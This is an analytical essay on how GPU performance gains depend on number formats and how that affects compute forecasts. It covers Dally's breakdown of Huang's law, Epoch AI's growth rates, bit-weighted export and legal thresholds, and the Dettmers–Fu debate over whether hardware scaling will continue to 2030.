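Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that this part of the work is harder to hand over to AI agents than most. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. An agent with that success rate can still save an engineer time, especially if a test quickly exposes the failures, but it can't yet bring up a new chip alone.

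## Statistics of hardware progress and the share owed to number formats

Better kernels can make a chip several times as fast after its release, but new chips have increased speed far more over a decade. Bill Dally of NVIDIA has broken down the growth in a single GPU's peak speed by cause, and Epoch AI has fitted growth rates to the specifications of many chips. Their results differ by orders of magnitude, mainly because they count operations in different number formats.

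### Huang's law

At Hot Chips in 2023, Dally presented a thousandfold gain in ten years. NVIDIA's K20X peaked at 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012, and the H100 at 4,000 trillion. IEEE Spectrum magazine had already named this trend Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, according to Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang’s Law*. Dally's breakdown has four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

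The complex instructions are mainly tensor core instructions. By Dally's energy figures, an FP16 multiply-add uses 31.5 pJ, including overhead, as a separate instruction, and 2.2 pJ as part of a tensor core instruction on the V100. This 14-fold saving is close to the factor of 12.5 he attributes to complex instructions.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the series to Blackwell, which peaks at 20,000 trillion operations per second. The gain became about 5,000-fold in twelve years:

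32 (formats) × 12.5 (instructions) × 3 (process) × 2 (sparsity) × 2 (chip area) = 4,800

Performance per watt rose only 1,250-fold, so a GPU's power must have risen about fourfold.

Dally explained the factors in a 2026 lecture in Singapore, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. He judges number formats by the energy the multiplier uses, so he credits the moves from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 with a factor of 4 each. He described the move to 4 bits as almost another 4, but the total of 32 for number formats leaves a factor of 2 for that step. Manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3 because the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold, even though the process names went from 28 to 4 nanometres. He admitted that NVIDIA "cheated a little bit" with Blackwell by counting two chips as one GPU.

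Instruction overhead is now about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, down from 2,000%. Removing the remaining overhead would save only a tenth of the total energy.

### What the series counts

The axis of Dally's chart is labeled INT8 operations, but the K20X had no fast 8-bit mode, so the series changes format partway through. The table compares his figures, in trillions of operations per second, with each chip's FP32 speed, taken from Epoch AI's list of chips and NVIDIA's specifications.

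| Chip | Year | Dally's figure | Format of that figure | FP32 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | 3.9 |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 | 6.8 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 10.6 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16 on tensor cores | 15.7 |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | INT8 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8, sparse | 19.5 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | FP8 or INT8, sparse | 67 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 80 |

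FP32 speed grew 17-fold up to the H100 and 20-fold up to Blackwell. That is about 30% a year, while Dally's series doubles every year.

Counting the change of format is partly fair, because people ran neural networks in FP32 in 2012 and many run them in 8 or 4 bits today. Counting sparsity is harder to justify, since most AI labs don't use it. Without sparsity, the gains are about 500-fold and 2,500-fold.

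Dally's factor for formats is also open to dispute. By the usual rule, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives, halving the bits only doubles a chip's speed. Peak rates suggest a different split of the same total:

| Step | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Faster FP32 on the ordinary units | 17 | 20 |
| Moving to tensor cores, in TF32 | 7.4 | 16 |
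| Shortening TF32 to FP8 or FP4 | 4 | 8 |
| Counting skipped zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Product | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |

This split understates the contribution of number formats. TF32 keeps only 10 mantissa bits, so part of the gain attributed to tensor cores comes from shorter numbers. The H100 is 30 times faster in FP8 than in FP32, but much of that gap comes from the tensor cores, so 30 is too high a factor for formats. The factor for formats up to the H100 therefore lies between 4 and 30, and Dally's 16 is a reasonable middle figure.

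Because these factors multiply, their shares add up to 100% only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a factor of 4 accounts for 20% of a thousandfold gain, a factor of 16 for 40% and a factor of 30 for 49%.

Peak rates can also understate progress. In MLPerf training tests that Dally also presented, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results 2.5 years earlier, but his peak-rate series rises only 3.2-fold between the two chips. Software explains much of the difference, since new code alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast.

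### Epoch AI's growth rates

In a 2023 study, Epoch AI measured progress separately for each number format. It compared the specifications of 47 AI chips released since 2010 with those of 1,948 other GPUs. Peak FP32 speed grew about 35% a year in both groups, doubling every 2.3 years. Transistor counts on the AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, and clock speeds showed no clear trend.

Too few chips had tensor cores for Epoch AI to fit a trend for the shorter formats, so it compared each chip's speed in those formats with the same chip's FP32 speed.

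| Format on tensor cores | Average speed relative to FP32 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 | 7 |
| FP16 | 8 | 15 |
| INT8 | 13 | 30 |
| INT4 | 18 | – |

The averages come from about ten chips or fewer per format and exclude chips that gain nothing from shorter number formats. Epoch AI calls its estimate for FP16 very speculative. Still, moving from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores gave users an eightfold gain, or three doublings, which is equivalent to seven years of FP32 progress.

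In this dataset, memory bandwidth doubled about every four years. At that rate it grows about sixfold in ten years, while FP32 speed grows 20-fold.

Epoch AI's newer growth figures also depend on number format. FP16 speed on ordinary units has grown by 36% a year, while the 2026 overview of AI chips reports that "raw machine learning performance" has grown by 60% a year since 2015. The higher figure presumably includes tensor cores and shorter formats.

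### From P100 to Rubin, counted three ways

The P100 and Rubin are ten years apart. The table lists their dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second, from NVIDIA (2016) for the P100 and NVIDIA's current product page for Rubin. The shortest floating-point format is FP16 on the P100 and NVFP4 on Rubin. The bit-weighted measure multiplies the speed in each format by the format's length in bits, for example 21.2 × 16 = 339 for the P100.

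| Measure | P100 | Rubin | Gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 10.6 | 130 | 12× | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Operations × bits | 339 | 140,000 | 410× | 83% | 14 months |
| Shortest floating-point format | 21.2 | 35,000 | 1,650× | 110% | 11 months |

The FP32 figure leaves out tensor cores, which perform most AI computation. The largest figure counts an operation in Rubin's shortest format (4 bits) as equal to one in the P100's shortest format (16 bits), so it is four times the bit-weighted figure.

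With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is 189-fold. FP4 provides the remaining factor of 8.75 in the 1,650-fold total, or 29% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The rule of thumb predicts a factor of 4 for a format a quarter as long, which would be 19% of the same growth. The actual factor is more than double that because NVIDIA gave Rubin much more circuitry for FP8 and FP4 than for BF16.

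Memory bandwidth rose 26-fold from the P100 to Rubin, more than FP32 speed did but far less than speed in the shortest format. To keep its arithmetic units fully used, the P100 had to do 58 operations on each FP16 number it read from memory, and Rubin has to do about 900 on each FP4 number. No training run has come near a 1,650-fold gain, because every successful 4-bit recipe does some of the work in longer formats.

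New formats also spread slowly, so a series based on the shortest format counts the gains too early. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to identify the training format of 272 of 837 notable AI models from their technical reports and code. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. The method made eight errors in a hand-checked sample of 194. Data are sparse for recent models because many leading companies no longer publish these details.

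### Weighting operations by bits

A chip has the same bit-weighted score in every format if halving the bits exactly doubles its speed. For example, the H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8, and the GB200 scores 40,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. Buyers and regulators can then compare chips without agreeing on a format.

The United States uses this quantity, called total processing performance, to decide which chips need an export licence. Its October 2023 rules set the main limit at 4,800, just below the A100's score of 4,992. A limit in plain operations per second would have to apply to a specific format, and a chip maker could stay under it by making its chip slower in that format and keeping it fast in the others. The H20, which NVIDIA made for China, scores only about 2,400, but the government restricted its export in April 2025 and loosened the rules later that year.

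Forecasters use the measure to combine different chips into one total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips that score at least 4,000 and at least 4 per square millimetre, and converts them into H100 equivalents.

The conversion has become less reliable because recent chips favour short formats. Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 and FP4. It equals 8.8 H100s by the higher score, but about four for training in BF16. Comparing its FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed would make it equal to almost 18.

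### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's 2026 price analysis also counts bit-operations. It combines the sales and prices of 24 chips from six companies to estimate how many bit-operations per second the average dollar bought in each quarter. After adjusting for inflation, that number rose from 0.56 trillion at the start of 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

Performance per dollar grew 49% a year on the fitted trend, with a range of 36–66%, or about 40% a year when comparing only the first and last quarters. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

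Part of the later gain depends on FP4. The GB200 offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 2.33 times, but the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 in FP8 or BF16. In those formats, the GB300 offers only about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar, so it is a worse buy than the GB200. The GB300 accounted for 53% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Using its FP8 speed instead lowers growth between the first and last quarters from 40% a year to 31%.

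The choice of measure matters even more over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 has 5.5 times the price of the P100, about 200 times the performance and 37 times the performance per dollar. The performance ratio fits the slower version of the P100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot and runs FP16 at 19 trillion operations per second. Compared with the faster version, which runs at 21.2 trillion, the ratio would be 177.

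According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. That figure matches a comparison of FP8 operations on the H100 with FP16 operations on the P100. The table shows both comparisons in each measure, using release prices for the H100 and 2025 dollars for the GB300.

| Gain over the P100 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 6× | 5.5× |
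| FP32 speed per dollar | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Bit-weighted speed per dollar | 9× | 37× |
| Shortest-format speed per dollar | 17× | about 140× |

NVIDIA's best chips have hardly improved in FP32 speed per dollar since 2016. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart based on Epoch AI's data, uses this measure, so it misses most of the gain for AI users. FP32 can also rank chips wrongly. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 speed per dollar, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gave about ten times as much per dollar in INT4.

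Epoch AI's prices are also biased in favor of Google's and Amazon's chips. These companies make chips mainly for themselves, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. This helps explain why Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar. All the performance figures are peak rates, which leave out the memory and communication limits that Epoch AI's inference index takes into account.

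### Chips and spending

Cheaper arithmetic explains only part of the growth in AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing compute growth by cost growth implies that performance per dollar has grown 1.43-fold a year, close to the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in compute and higher spending for the rest.

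Dally gives chips a larger role. In the Singapore lecture, he estimated that training compute grew 10-million-fold between AlexNet and the leading models of 2024. He attributed a factor of 5,000 to faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 to using more of them, so by his estimate faster GPUs account for just over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

But the 5,000-fold gain uses Blackwell's sparse FP4 rate, and developers trained the models of that period mostly in 16 bits on older chips. The peak rate rose about 250-fold from the K20X in FP32 to the H100 in BF16, which is a third of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. More chips and longer runs would then have to supply the remaining factor of 40,000.

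### Legal thresholds for training compute

Several laws impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations carries systemic risk, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. None of these laws specifies a number format, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

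Counting operations without weighting them by bits makes sense for laws on models, even though export rules weight chips by bits. The number of operations in a training run depends on the model's size and the number of tokens, and hardly changes with the format. If the laws did weight operations by bits, a developer could cut a model's score to as little as a quarter by training in FP4 instead of BF16, with nearly the same result.

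Shorter formats reduce the GPU-hours needed to reach the thresholds. At the speeds NVIDIA measured when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on GB300s, 10²⁶ operations take 13.2 million GPU-hours in FP8 and 7.6 million in NVFP4.

Formats also matter to a regulator who has to estimate a run's compute from outside. The usual method multiplies the number of chips by the hours, the peak rate and an assumed utilisation. The GB300's peak is six times as high in FP4 as in BF16, so an estimate that combines the wrong format's peak with a typical utilisation could be off by up to a factor of six.

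### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters often multiply hardware progress by algorithmic progress, which is the drop in compute a model needs to reach a given quality. A shorter number format needs both a chip that runs it fast and a method that keeps the model accurate, so the same speedup can be counted twice, once in each factor.

Suppose a company replaces its chips with new ones that run FP8 at the same speed and FP4 twice as fast. Its engineers adapt their training recipe to FP4, and training becomes 1.44 times as fast, as in NVIDIA's test of the 405-billion-parameter model on the GB200. An analyst who measures hardware by its speed in the shortest format records a factor of 2. If the company also reports the 1.44 as algorithmic progress, the two multiply to 2.9, double the real gain. The 1.44 is correctly split into a hardware gain of 2 and a fall in utilisation to 72% of its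 old level.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this double counting may inflate an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that improvements of this kind gave about a fourfold gain each year. The post gives a similar example that involves no new number format. A company buys more chips, communication problems cut its utilisation from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers may count this as a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation should not count it again. The post's author has never trained a language model and presents the double counting as a guess about Amodei's figure.

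An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who measures hardware in FP32 and algorithms by the number of operations needed for a given quality misses the gain from FP4 entirely, because the new chips have the same FP32 speed as the old ones and the model needs at least as many operations as before.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress depend directly on the choice of hardware series. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the fall in the price of running open models of a given quality and divides it by the fall in hardware prices. It arrives at about threefold a year, according to the blog post. To see how much the divisor matters, suppose that the price of a given quality falls fivefold in a year, and use the growth in speed per dollar from the P100 to the GB300:

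| Hardware measure | Growth per dollar, per year | Algorithmic progress left over, per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4% | 4.8× |
| Bit-weighted | 47% | 3.4× |
| Shortest format | 70% | 2.9× |

After five years, the highest and lowest of these estimates would differ about elevenfold.

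## Forecasts: whether gains from formats and co-design will continue

Projecting past growth in GPU speed into the future means assuming that its causes will last, but some cannot. For example, NVIDIA can move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only once. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu, two researchers who specialise in making models run efficiently, reached opposite conclusions about how much room for improvement is left.

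### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University, whose 2022 experiments favoured 4-bit weights, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. He attributes later gains to individual features such as 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, Hopper's copy engine, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers, and thinks no more such features remain to be added. He still sees value in better racks, for example to move KV caches quickly between GPUs, but expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

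Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel across the chip, so memory takes up a growing share of the silicon. He says a chip with a peak of 10 quintillion operations per second would be easy to build but useless, because memory could not keep up. At Rubin's ratio of memory speed to FP8 speed, such a chip would need about 11,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 570 times what Rubin has.

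He also argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially more compute, and that cheaper arithmetic used to offset much of the cost. Without those savings, he expects scaling to continue for one or two more years. He had already left quantisation research in August 2024 because he saw diminishing returns.

Dan Fu of Together AI, who co-wrote the first FlashAttention paper and teaches at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's summary, he argues that large training runs use only about 20% of their chips' peak and that better kernels and 4-bit training can recover much of the rest. He also calls current models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips. When he wrote, clusters of more than 100,000 latest-generation GPUs had barely produced a model. The two men debated these points on The MAD Podcast's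 *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026.

### Designing the rack, the model and the kernel together

NVIDIA's answer to Dettmers is to improve the whole data centre. It says it designed Rubin's GPUs, CPUs, network chips, power supply and cooling as one system. The CPU, for example, has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, three times as much as its predecessor, and its link to the GPUs is twice as fast. Serving engines can therefore keep KV caches in CPU memory instead of in scarce HBM.

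NVIDIA projects that Rubin will produce tokens at a tenth of Blackwell's cost. A Rubin GPU is 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and reads memory 2.4 times as fast, so at least another factor of three has to come from the links between chips, from software or from a workload that suits the new rack. Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan*, a summary of an interview with NVIDIA's technology chief, mentions tenfold gains every year across entire systems. NVIDIA's projection for Rubin, spread over the two years since Blackwell, is only a 3.2-fold gain a year.

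Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in a June 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital (*Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*) that tuning the model, the kernels and the chip together turns several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. His main example is DeepSeek, which designed the experts in its models to fit Hopper.

A hundredfold speedup takes nearly seven doublings that don't overlap, but many of the gains from formats and co-design do overlap. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60% of a training step. A format that doubles the speed of matrix multiplication makes the whole step 1.43 times as fast. A kernel that doubles that speed again makes the step 1.82 times as fast as it was originally, rather than 4 times, because the other 40% of the original step time hasn't changed.

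Co-design also makes a model harder to run well on other chips. Patel says that Google's TPUs struggle to run DeepSeek's model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic favour different hardware because OpenAI's models are sparser and Anthropic's are denser. He estimates that the price of output of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.5-fold a year, so if he is right, almost all of the fall in price comes from smaller models, better software and price competition. His estimate doesn't show how much of the fall is due to co-design.

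### Formats below 4 bits

Dettmers expects any further change of number format to improve either memory use or arithmetic speed and worsen the other. Evidence since his essay mostly supports this. Weights of 2 or 3 bits save memory without speeding up the arithmetic, and the two-operand method of Khaki and colleagues improves accuracy but is slower.

With NVFP4's block scales, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per value instead of 4.5, a 1.8-fold reduction. It would be worthwhile only if a 2-bit model could match a 4-bit one with fewer than 1.8 times as many parameters. Under the scaling law that Kumar and colleagues fitted, training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. They fitted it to small models, so a large ternary model that worked well could still overturn it.

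NVIDIA has so far stayed at 4 bits and built more circuits for it. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell Ultra gained more than 50% in FP4 speed because NVIDIA replaced many of the units for FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use, while memory speed stayed at 8 terabytes per second. Rubin's ordinary FP64 units perform 33 trillion operations per second, down from Blackwell's 40 trillion. For FP64 matrix multiplication, NVIDIA now makes several passes over the tensor cores in shorter formats, which reaches 200 trillion. NVIDIA can keep adding FP4 circuits this way only while it has other circuits to shrink.

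Fu's argument depends on 4-bit training becoming normal, not on even shorter formats. The published recipes for it still run part of every model in 8 or 16 bits. On this point, the two disagree more about how much of the hardware's capability software has used than about the hardware itself.

### Memory as the limit

Rubin's FP8 speed grew more than its memory bandwidth, which widened the gap that worries Dettmers. But the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory has kept rising since the P100, rather than improving in the single step he describes, though it has risen more slowly than the speed of arithmetic in short formats. Rubin's version has an interface twice as wide as Blackwell's.

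The limit also weakens one of Fu's arguments. He counts the low utilisation of arithmetic units during inference as room for improvement, but better kernels can't raise it where memory speed is the bottleneck.

Latency is also an obstacle. For one B200 setup, SemiAnalysis calculates that memory bandwidth would allow 3,047 tokens per second for each user, but says that GPUs come nowhere near that rate. They lose time starting many small kernels, which the TileRT engine avoids. SemiAnalysis also notes that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency, the wait before data starts to arrive, has not improved. Software can hide that wait only if it has other work to do in the meantime.

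Racks have helped most with both problems because they let more GPUs share a model's weights over fast links. *GTC 2025 recap* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's annual conference, says that the company was preparing 600-kilowatt racks for 2027. The GPUs in a GB200 rack draw about 86 kilowatts. The recap also reports that GPUs produce more tokens per unit of power when more of them are within reach of copper NVLink cables. That reach is short, so copper racks can't grow indefinitely. Dettmers expects rack-level gains to end in 2027, the year the new racks are planned for, and only results from 2028 onwards can show whether he was right.

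### How far utilisation can rise

Together AI's summary says that co-design will deliver the next tenfold gain in performance, but measurements of training support a smaller one. Better software might double the speed of large FP8 runs, and moving to NVFP4 made training 1.44 to 1.73 times faster in NVIDIA's tests of a 405-billion-parameter model. Combined, these would give a speedup of about 3 to 3.5 times, though the tests ran on far fewer GPUs than a leading model needs.

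Utilisation has a ceiling, so raising it is also a one-time gain. But each new chip creates more room for improvement, as when FlashAttention had to be rewritten for Hopper and again for Blackwell. The room for improvement that Fu describes will last as long as peak rates keep rising, which Dettmers doubts. If Dettmers is right, programmers will eventually use the chips' full speed, and growth from both peak rates and utilisation will end.

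Fu also expects AI to help software catch up faster. On the podcast he called GPU kernels the "final boss" of programming and said agents could already help write them. OpenAI's 25% success rate on code for serving models suggests people will direct this work for some time.

### Do models lag behind chips?

Fu's point about timing was accurate when he made it. NVIDIA announced Hopper in 2022, and DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on Hopper GPUs, came out in December 2024. As of August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run that had been completed on Blackwell racks.

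In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

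In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats the data as conclusive evidence for the claim in his title. The data count against the expectation that progress would stall for lack of cheaper compute, at least in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the chips, because the loss figures are published without the compute, GPU type or number format used for each model.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that would fit Fu's argument. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used a large stock of idle compute in several quick steps. The sudden acceleration would then be a delayed gain from existing chips and research, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up. gw treats this as the default explanation but does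 not claim that it is certainly true.

Better methods could also explain much of the fall in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A lower loss per operation would not be evidence for or against Dettmers's claim. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, but notes that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. This omission matters because the newest chips may go to reinforcement learning first. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, argues that the first batch of a new chip is too small to serve a flagship model to every user, so it suits training the next model.

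### Does a one-time gain count?

Dettmers's dates are slightly off, since NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, before the supposed peak. His broader point about the causes is better supported. In Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100, manufacturing contributed a factor of 2.5, or 13% on a logarithmic scale. Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity accounted for the rest, and NVIDIA can't repeat those steps in the same form.

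Still, Rubin delivered a step that isn't on Dettmers's list when it achieved a 3.5-fold gain in FP8, a format he had considered exhausted. Rubin does no more BF16 computation per transistor than Blackwell, so Dettmers's forecast is nearly correct for 16-bit training.

A commenter on a compute forecast by Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, distrusts the label "one-time". Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is probably made of one-time factors too, which different people notice at different times. The label does fit number formats, because they have a known lower limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. A forecaster can reasonably expect some unknown improvement, but not another three halvings.

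Cutting NVIDIA's profit margin could also lower the price of compute, but only once. According to the same discussion, the avoidable margin is at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing all of it would provide at most about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar, a gain that ordinary progress of 1.4-fold a year would match in less than three years.

### Nesov's projection in three formats

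In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forecast, Nesov counts compute in BF16 and assumes that a pretraining run lasts 3.5 months at 40% utilisation.

| System | GPUs | Peak per GPU (trillion per second) | Total peak (10¹⁸ per second) | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2022) | 24,000 A100 | 300 | 7.2 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Leading models of 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1,000 | 100 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| OpenAI's Abilene site (2026) | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 2,500 | 1,100 | 4 × 10²⁷ |

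Total speed grows about 150-fold in four years, or 3.5-fold a year. The number of GPUs rises 18-fold and the speed of each GPU about 8-fold, so faster chips account for roughly two fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

The next table shows the Abilene run recalculated in three formats for 440,000 GB200 GPUs. The third column keeps Nesov's 40% and changes only the peak rate. The fourth uses the speeds NVIDIA measured when training Llama 3.1 405B on GB200s, which were 1,557 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 2,241 trillion in NVFP4.

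| Format | Total peak (10²¹ per second) | Operations at 40% of peak | Operations at measured speeds | Yearly growth in peak since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.1 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | – | 3.5× |
| FP8 | 2.2 | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.2× |
| NVFP4 | 4.4 | 16 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.0× |

Forecasts for the same building with the same chips thus differ fourfold. Using measured speeds narrows the range to 2.2-fold, and accounting for accuracy narrows it further. If an NVFP4 run needed 60% more tokens to match BF16, as a rough extrapolation from NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test suggests, its 9.1 × 10²⁷ operations would be equivalent to 5.7 × 10²⁷ in BF16. NVIDIA's largest models had a smaller loss gap, so they would need fewer extra tokens.

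Rubin makes the choice of format matter more. Nesov projects a $140 billion system in 2028 with a BF16 peak of 1.5 × 10²² operations per second, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. If that system used Rubin GPUs, its peak would be 4.4 times as high in FP8 and 8.75 times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16. A forecaster who carelessly used the NVFP4 peak could therefore put the same run above 4 × 10²⁹ operations. That 8.75-fold difference equals more than six years of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

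On the H100, training in FP8 was 1.46 times as fast as in BF16, which implies that about 63% of the step sped up. If the same share ran 4.4 times as fast on Rubin, the whole step would be only 1.9 times as fast.

### Growth to 2030

Nesov expects rising spending to sustain growth in AI compute until about 2028. Keeping the same pace would take a $770 billion system by 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay for unless AI has become far more capable. He therefore expects growth to slow after 2028 to the rate at which performance per dollar improves, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, matching the 2,000-fold rise of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years. One commenter expects growth of 1.56-fold a year, with 1.3-fold from greater chip production and 1.2-fold from better hardware.

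The table compares the two sides' views under the same assumption, that a leading system costs $25 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in both 2028 and 2030. It gives each system's real training speed as a multiple of the 2026 system's, assuming the 2026 system trains in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

| Assumption | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar stops improving (Dettmers) | 5.6× | 5.6× |
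| Performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year (Nesov) | 11× | 22× |
| The same, plus a one-time 2.2-fold gain from 4-bit training and better kernels (Fu) | 25× | 48× |

The 2.2 in the last row comes from the measured NVFP4 speed on the GB200. This is a cautious reading of Fu, and Patel would add more for models designed around the chip, but the extra gain equals only about two and a half years of Nesov's trend. Spending accounts for the same 5.6-fold increase in all three rows, so up to 2028 the decision to build such a system matters about as much as the dispute over chips. From 2028 to 2030, growth depends almost entirely on which side of that dispute is right, because it would be zero on one view and at least twofold on the other.

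The clearest test will be FP8 speed per dollar in the generation after Rubin. If it is no better than Rubin's, Dettmers will have been right about the hardware, though a few years early. Growth of 1.4-fold a year would nearly double it in two years. The comparison has to stay within one format, because people who expect gains to continue would count a move to fewer bits as progress, while Dettmers would count it as a last one-time gain.

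Fu's forecast would gain support if developers pretrained leading models mostly in 4 bits, with a loss gap well below 1%, and reached 40% of the FP8 peak or more on clusters of 100,000 GPUs. Benchmarks such as InferenceX can measure rack-level gains by comparing the cost per token of the same model on the 2027 racks and Rubin's 72-GPU racks. Loss curves could test the claim that models lag behind chips if developers published each model's GPU-hours, chip type and number format with its loss.
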